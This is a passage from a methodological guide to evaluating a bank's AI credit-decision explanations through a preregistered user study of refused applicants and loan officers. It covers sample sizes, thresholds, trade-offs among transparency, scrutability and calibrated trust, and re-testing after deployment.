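The study has one main result for each of the bank's three claims: the share of refused applicants who predict at least eight of ten changes correctly, the share who get a false entry corrected, and the share of loan officers whose estimates of repayment are within ten percentage points for both salaried and self-employed applicants. The limit of 10% on false disputes remains part of the second claim. All other results, including the questionnaires, are secondary. With one main result per claim, the bank can't pick whichever of a dozen measures looks best. To check that the specification is precise enough, the researcher can give two colleagues the same invented results and ask whether the bank has passed. If they disagree, the specification needs more work.

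The participants should be people the bank has recently refused and officers who use the model. Online volunteers are cheaper and easier to find, but they may know little about lending. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on explanations of credit limits, 81% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with applying for one. Such people could stand in for first-time applicants, but not for officers. Refused applicants who agree to take part may be more confident or angrier than those who decline, so the researcher should compare their age, first language and type of loan with those of all refused applicants. If the differences are large, the result may not apply to those who declined.

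A simulated AI lets the researcher fully control when it is wrong, but it has no reasoning that an explanation could faithfully describe. Drawing on a reading of 1,012 papers, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein observe in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* that most papers proposing new methods never show users an explanation, while user studies often test simulated explanations that no method produced. Few researchers study a method all the way from the model to the user.

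The bank should therefore use its real model and record the outputs in advance, so that all participants see the same ones. It should also run the deletion tests before recruiting anyone, and postpone the study if the explanations fail them.

### Planned errors and comparison groups

The applicants get a fictional file with one false entry as the planned error, except for a control group, whose file has no errors.

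The officers work with past loans. Half get advice from the real model and half from a version that overrates self-employed applicants. The study uses overrating because a version that underrated the self-employed would approve only the safest of them, and these would repay more often than before. Since the bank's claim covers only approved applicants, that fault would look like an improvement.

A pilot with a dozen people will usually show whether the chosen errors are too easy or too hard to find. If everybody finds the false entry, or nobody does, the full study can't show whether one notice works better than another.

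Each applicant receives one of three notices: one with the real reasons, a placebo of the same length with no real explanation, or a bare refusal. The notices should concern only fictional files, because lenders must give real applicants their reasons.

The officers see the same three kinds of explanation screen, which, with two versions of the model, makes six groups. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses a similar design, a loan simulation in which systems of varying reliability give no, basic, contextual or interactive explanations. It predicts that interactive explanations will produce the highest trust. Following Miller, the bank should instead predict a wider gap in trust between the good and faulty versions.

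A further group could see plausible but false reasons. Such tests are rare. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 experiments and found only two that varied how faithful the explanation was. But an extra group requires more people, and the researcher would have to tell participants afterwards that the reasons were false, so this test is better left to a follow-up study.

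At the end, participants should list the reasons they saw. If people who got the empty notice list as many as people who got the real one, they were probably guessing, and the comparison between the notices means little.

### The order of the tests

| Stage | Refused applicants | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the notice, rate their understanding and say how many of ten predictions they expect to get right | Estimate repayment among applicants approved by the model they use at work |
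| 2 | Predict the effects of ten changes to the file | Judge 40 past applications with advice from one version of the model |
| 3 | Look for a false entry and report it | Predict that version's output for 20 new files, without advice or explanations |
| 4 | Say whether they expect the bank to change its decision | Estimate repayment among applicants approved by that version |
| 5 | Answer the questionnaires | Answer the questionnaires |

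The officers answer the bank's main question first because the experiment could change their answer. They make their predictions after working with the model, when they have had a chance to learn how it behaves and have no advice to copy. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. Their 236 participants first estimated house prices with an AI's estimate in view, then predicted the AI's estimates for other houses, and finally chose for each house whether to rely on the AI or on themselves.

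Whatever order the researcher chooses, taking one measure can affect the next. Applicants who have just rated how well they understand a notice may reread it more carefully, so a random half should skip that question. Similarly, only half the officers should decide on each file before they see the advice. If results differ between the halves, the researcher should report them separately and rely more on the half whose procedure is closer to ordinary work.

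The study also has to be short enough for people to finish carefully. Mangold and colleagues want evaluations to cover seven areas, including emotion, usability and the user's own characteristics, but Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein see a trade-off between the number of properties covered and what a user study can manage. This study should measure fewer properties, because rushed answers would spoil the main results too. Guesmi and colleagues' questionnaire alone took 48 minutes, and they excluded five of 36 people for repetitive answers or failed attention checks. If the bank shuffles the files and accuracy still falls towards the end, the session is too long.

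### How many people

To detect a difference between two averages, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) uses the same standards to calculate that it needs 130 people per group for a d of 0.35, and raises this to 150 to allow for technical problems. The allowance is sensible, since *Explanation Navigator* needed 318 people, recruited 320 and had only 316 left after exclusions.

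The bank's main results are proportions, which need a different sample-size calculation. If 60% of applicants with the empty notice and 75% with the real one would pass the prediction test, the bank needs about 150 people in each group to detect the difference.

Showing that a result exceeds a threshold can take far more people. Suppose the bank wants an 80% chance of showing that more than 75% of applicants pass, and accepts a 5% risk of claiming this when the true share is only 75%. It needs about 100 applicants if the true share is 85%, but about 440 if it is 80%.

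The number of officers limits how much information the study can gather. If the bank has 60 officers and each makes 40 decisions, each of the six groups has ten officers and 400 decisions. But one officer's decisions resemble each other, so 400 decisions from ten people carry less information than 400 from different people. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of decisions per person and r is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If r is 0.1, the divisor is 4.9, so the 400 decisions carry about as much information as 82 independent decisions.

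That is enough to detect only large differences. To detect smaller ones, the bank could recruit officers from other lenders, or have each officer work with both versions on different days, with half of them starting with the faulty one. Asking the same officers to judge more files would help very little, because with 80 files each, a group's decisions would provide about as much information as 90 independent decisions. Results that are compatible with both success and failure are a sign that the study was too small.

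### Preregistration, analysis and reporting

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, main outcome measures, exclusions and planned analysis before collecting data. It matters more in a combined study because there are more results to choose from. If there are no real effects, 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹²). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that the field lacks its own standards for studies of how much AI helps people. It points to registries such as AsPredicted and to CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials. The bank can still explore its data if it labels unplanned findings as such. If the plan is public, anyone can check for a breach by comparing it with the published results.

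The researcher should report each main result with its margin of error, next to its threshold. Analysing each officer's 40 decisions needs a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences in officers' accuracy and in the difficulty of the files. *Explanation Navigator* and Röber and colleagues both used such models. Treating all 2,400 decisions as independent will make the margins of error much too narrow.

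Balog and Radlinski excluded people whose positive and negative answers often conflicted, and report that keeping them would have lowered the alphas by about 0.07. The bank should likewise report its results with and without the people it excluded. If the real notice does better only after exclusions, the bank may have removed some careful participants along with the careless ones.

A one-page reporting sheet lets outsiders judge the study without reconstructing it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for the reasons behind the sample size, how multiple comparisons were handled, what was planned in advance and how the tasks were constructed. The bank should also report the model version, the exact wording of notices and questions, the share of cases the model got wrong, the number of people who dropped out of each group, and who paid for the study. The sheet should state even the basic design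 clearly. The abstract by Röber and colleagues calls their experiment "within-subjects", which normally means that everyone tries every condition, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation.

### Reading patterns of results

| Result | Likely meaning | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| People say they understand but predict poorly | False reassurance | Whether the test changes were unusually hard |
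| People say they understand little but decide well | A demanding but useful explanation | Whether they also do well when the model is wrong |
| People predict well but miss the model's errors | They know its habits but not its faults | Whether they had the knowledge to see the errors |
| People make the right correction but the decision stays the same | Scrutability in appearance only | Whether the correction reached the model |
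| The real and empty notices do equally well | The content adds little | Whether people read the notices, and whether the study was large enough |
| Trust rises equally in the good and faulty versions | Persuasion | Whether officers had any means of noticing the fault |
| Trust falls after the bank discloses a real fault | Probably better calibration | Whether trust is now too low |
| Officers know the model's success rate but follow its wrong advice | Trust that is right on average but not case by case | Whether the wrong advice was recognisable |

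Röber and colleagues showed some participants interval counterfactuals, which give a range of changes that would alter the AI's estimate instead of a single change. These participants estimated prices more accurately than the group without explanations and later chose to rely on the AI more often, but they were no better at predicting the AI's estimates. Röber and colleagues interpret the greater accuracy as better understanding and the greater reliance as more trust. However, participants could have produced both results by following the AI more closely, since it tended to be more accurate than they were. The study did not include a faulty AI, so we don't know whether these participants would have followed one just as readily.

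*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports the pattern in the second row. In the experiment, 288 people decided on eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI alone, or with an AI and one of four kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, but these explanations improved accuracy overall and increased reliance on the AI when it was right. A bank that chose an explanation only by how clear users found it might have rejected a useful one.

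The researcher has to look for these patterns in each person's results, because group totals can hide them. Suppose 150 of 200 applicants say they understand the notice and 120 pass the prediction test. The number who feel they understand but fail could be as low as 30, if everyone who passed also felt they understood, or as high as 80, if all 50 people who felt unsure passed. If separate groups answered the two questions, the bank could not tell where in that range the number falls.

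### Who decides what is good enough

Suppose 123 of 150 applicants, or 82%, get the false entry corrected. The bank's threshold is 80%, so it might announce a pass. But the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 87%, so a consumer organisation could reply that the bank has not proved its claim. Deciding which side should get the benefit of the doubt is not a statistical question. When a mistake can prevent someone from getting a mortgage, the bank should have to show that even the low end of the range is acceptable, since it chose the system and can afford a larger study.

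The choice of threshold is easier to discuss in numbers of people than in percentages. Say the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, 200 of them because of a false entry. If every refused applicant checked their file, a success rate of 80% would leave 40 people wrongly refused, and a rate of 90% would leave 20. If 10% of the other 9,800 disputed a correct entry, staff would also have 980 needless disputes to review. The bank knows what those reviews cost, but applicants understand the harm of a wrongful refusal better than it does.

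Neither side should therefore set the threshold alone. A regulator could set a minimum for all lenders, and a panel that includes refused applicants could decide how far above it this bank should go. They could also use the existing process as a benchmark. A new notice that helps 70% of people is a clear gain if the old one helped 40%, even though it misses the target. Such comparisons can help decide whether to adopt the notice, but they don't make the original claim true.

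The panel should also set a minimum for each important group, because an overall rate of 80% could consist of 85% among native speakers and 60% among non-native speakers, who make up a fifth of applicants.

### When the standards conflict

Some apparent conflicts come from loose definitions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a more transparent explanation may not increase trust if it reveals undesirable behaviour. This isn't a conflict if the aim is calibrated trust, as with the sports car rule.

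Other conflicts remain even when the bank defines its terms carefully. More detail can make an explanation more complete but slower to use. Guesmi and colleagues found that ratings of how quickly an explanation helped people judge recommendations fell from 3.73 out of 5 for the simplest explanations to 3.11 for the most detailed. The bank can reduce this conflict by showing the main reasons first and putting the rest behind a link, but then it has to measure how many people open the link.

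Scrutability can also reduce the model's accuracy. If applicants could change their recorded income without proof, some would exaggerate it, and officers who had correctly judged the model's earlier success rate would then trust it too much. Requiring evidence would prevent this but would also exclude people who have a valid correction but no documents. The bank should report how many corrections it rejects for lack of proof, and not count them all as mistaken.

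### The case for and against a single score

A single score has advantages. A bank choosing between ten vendors needs some way to rank them, and few customers will read a table of 15 results. If everyone agrees on the formula in advance, it is also harder for vendors to advertise only their best figure.

When the three measures are combined into one score, the ranking of systems may depend mostly on the weights. Suppose system A scores 90 for transparency, 30 for scrutability and 90 for calibrated trust, while system B scores 70 on each. With equal weights, both average 70. If transparency counts double, A leads by 75 to 70, and if scrutability counts double, B leads by 70 to 60. The average also hides the fact that A's correction process fails most people.

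Adding scores makes most sense when they are noisy measures of the same thing, like the items of a good scale. The three standards are different things, and in the bank's study the first two results come from applicants and the third from officers. A total that mixes ratings with performance is even harder to interpret. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, participants' perceptions of the explanations differed from the actual effects, so an average of the two would not have described either one.

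Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein want evaluations to reveal an explanation method's strengths and weaknesses, so that people can weigh the trade-offs for their own application. The bank should likewise publish its three main results side by side. If a buyer needs a simple rule, it can require a system to pass all three thresholds and then choose among those that do. This rule still involves a value judgement, because failing any one threshold rules a system out, but the judgement is at least visible.

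A useful combined figure is the share of applicants who both pass the prediction test and get the false entry corrected. If 75% pass the test and 80% get the entry corrected, the share who do both could be anywhere from 55% to 75%. The combined figure requires no weights, and it comes closer to what an applicant needs than either result alone.

### Measuring again after deployment

A result applies to the model, notice and customers that the bank tested, and all three can change. Suppose an update raises repayment among approved salaried applicants from 85% to 97% and lowers it among approved self-employed applicants from 75% to 65%. If the bank approves equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises from 80% to 81%, and the vendor can truthfully call this an improvement. But if an officer's estimates were right before the update, they are now 12 points too low for salaried applicants and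 10 points too high for self-employed applicants.

Repeating the whole study after every update would be too expensive. The bank can rerun the deletion and edit tests each time because they need no participants. It can repeat the tests with people when an update changes many decisions or the main reasons for them.

Between full studies, the bank could test 50 applicants each quarter. If the true success rate stayed at 80%, quarterly results would typically range from about 69% to 91% by chance, so one poor quarter is weak evidence of a decline. Combining four quarters narrows the range to about 74% to 86%, but mixes results from before and after any update during the year. Each round should use new participants, who have not learned the test, and a mix of old and new files. If scores rise on the old files but not on the new ones, the bank has probably improved its notices only for the cases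 in the test.

Calibrated trust is the slowest of the three to check, because the bank may wait years to learn who repaid. Until then, it can run the new model on past loans with known outcomes and use its success rate on them as a provisional benchmark. This benchmark will be misleading if the economy or the bank's customers have changed since those loans were made. The bank should tell officers that the published rate is an estimate, and repeat the comparison when the first new loans mature.
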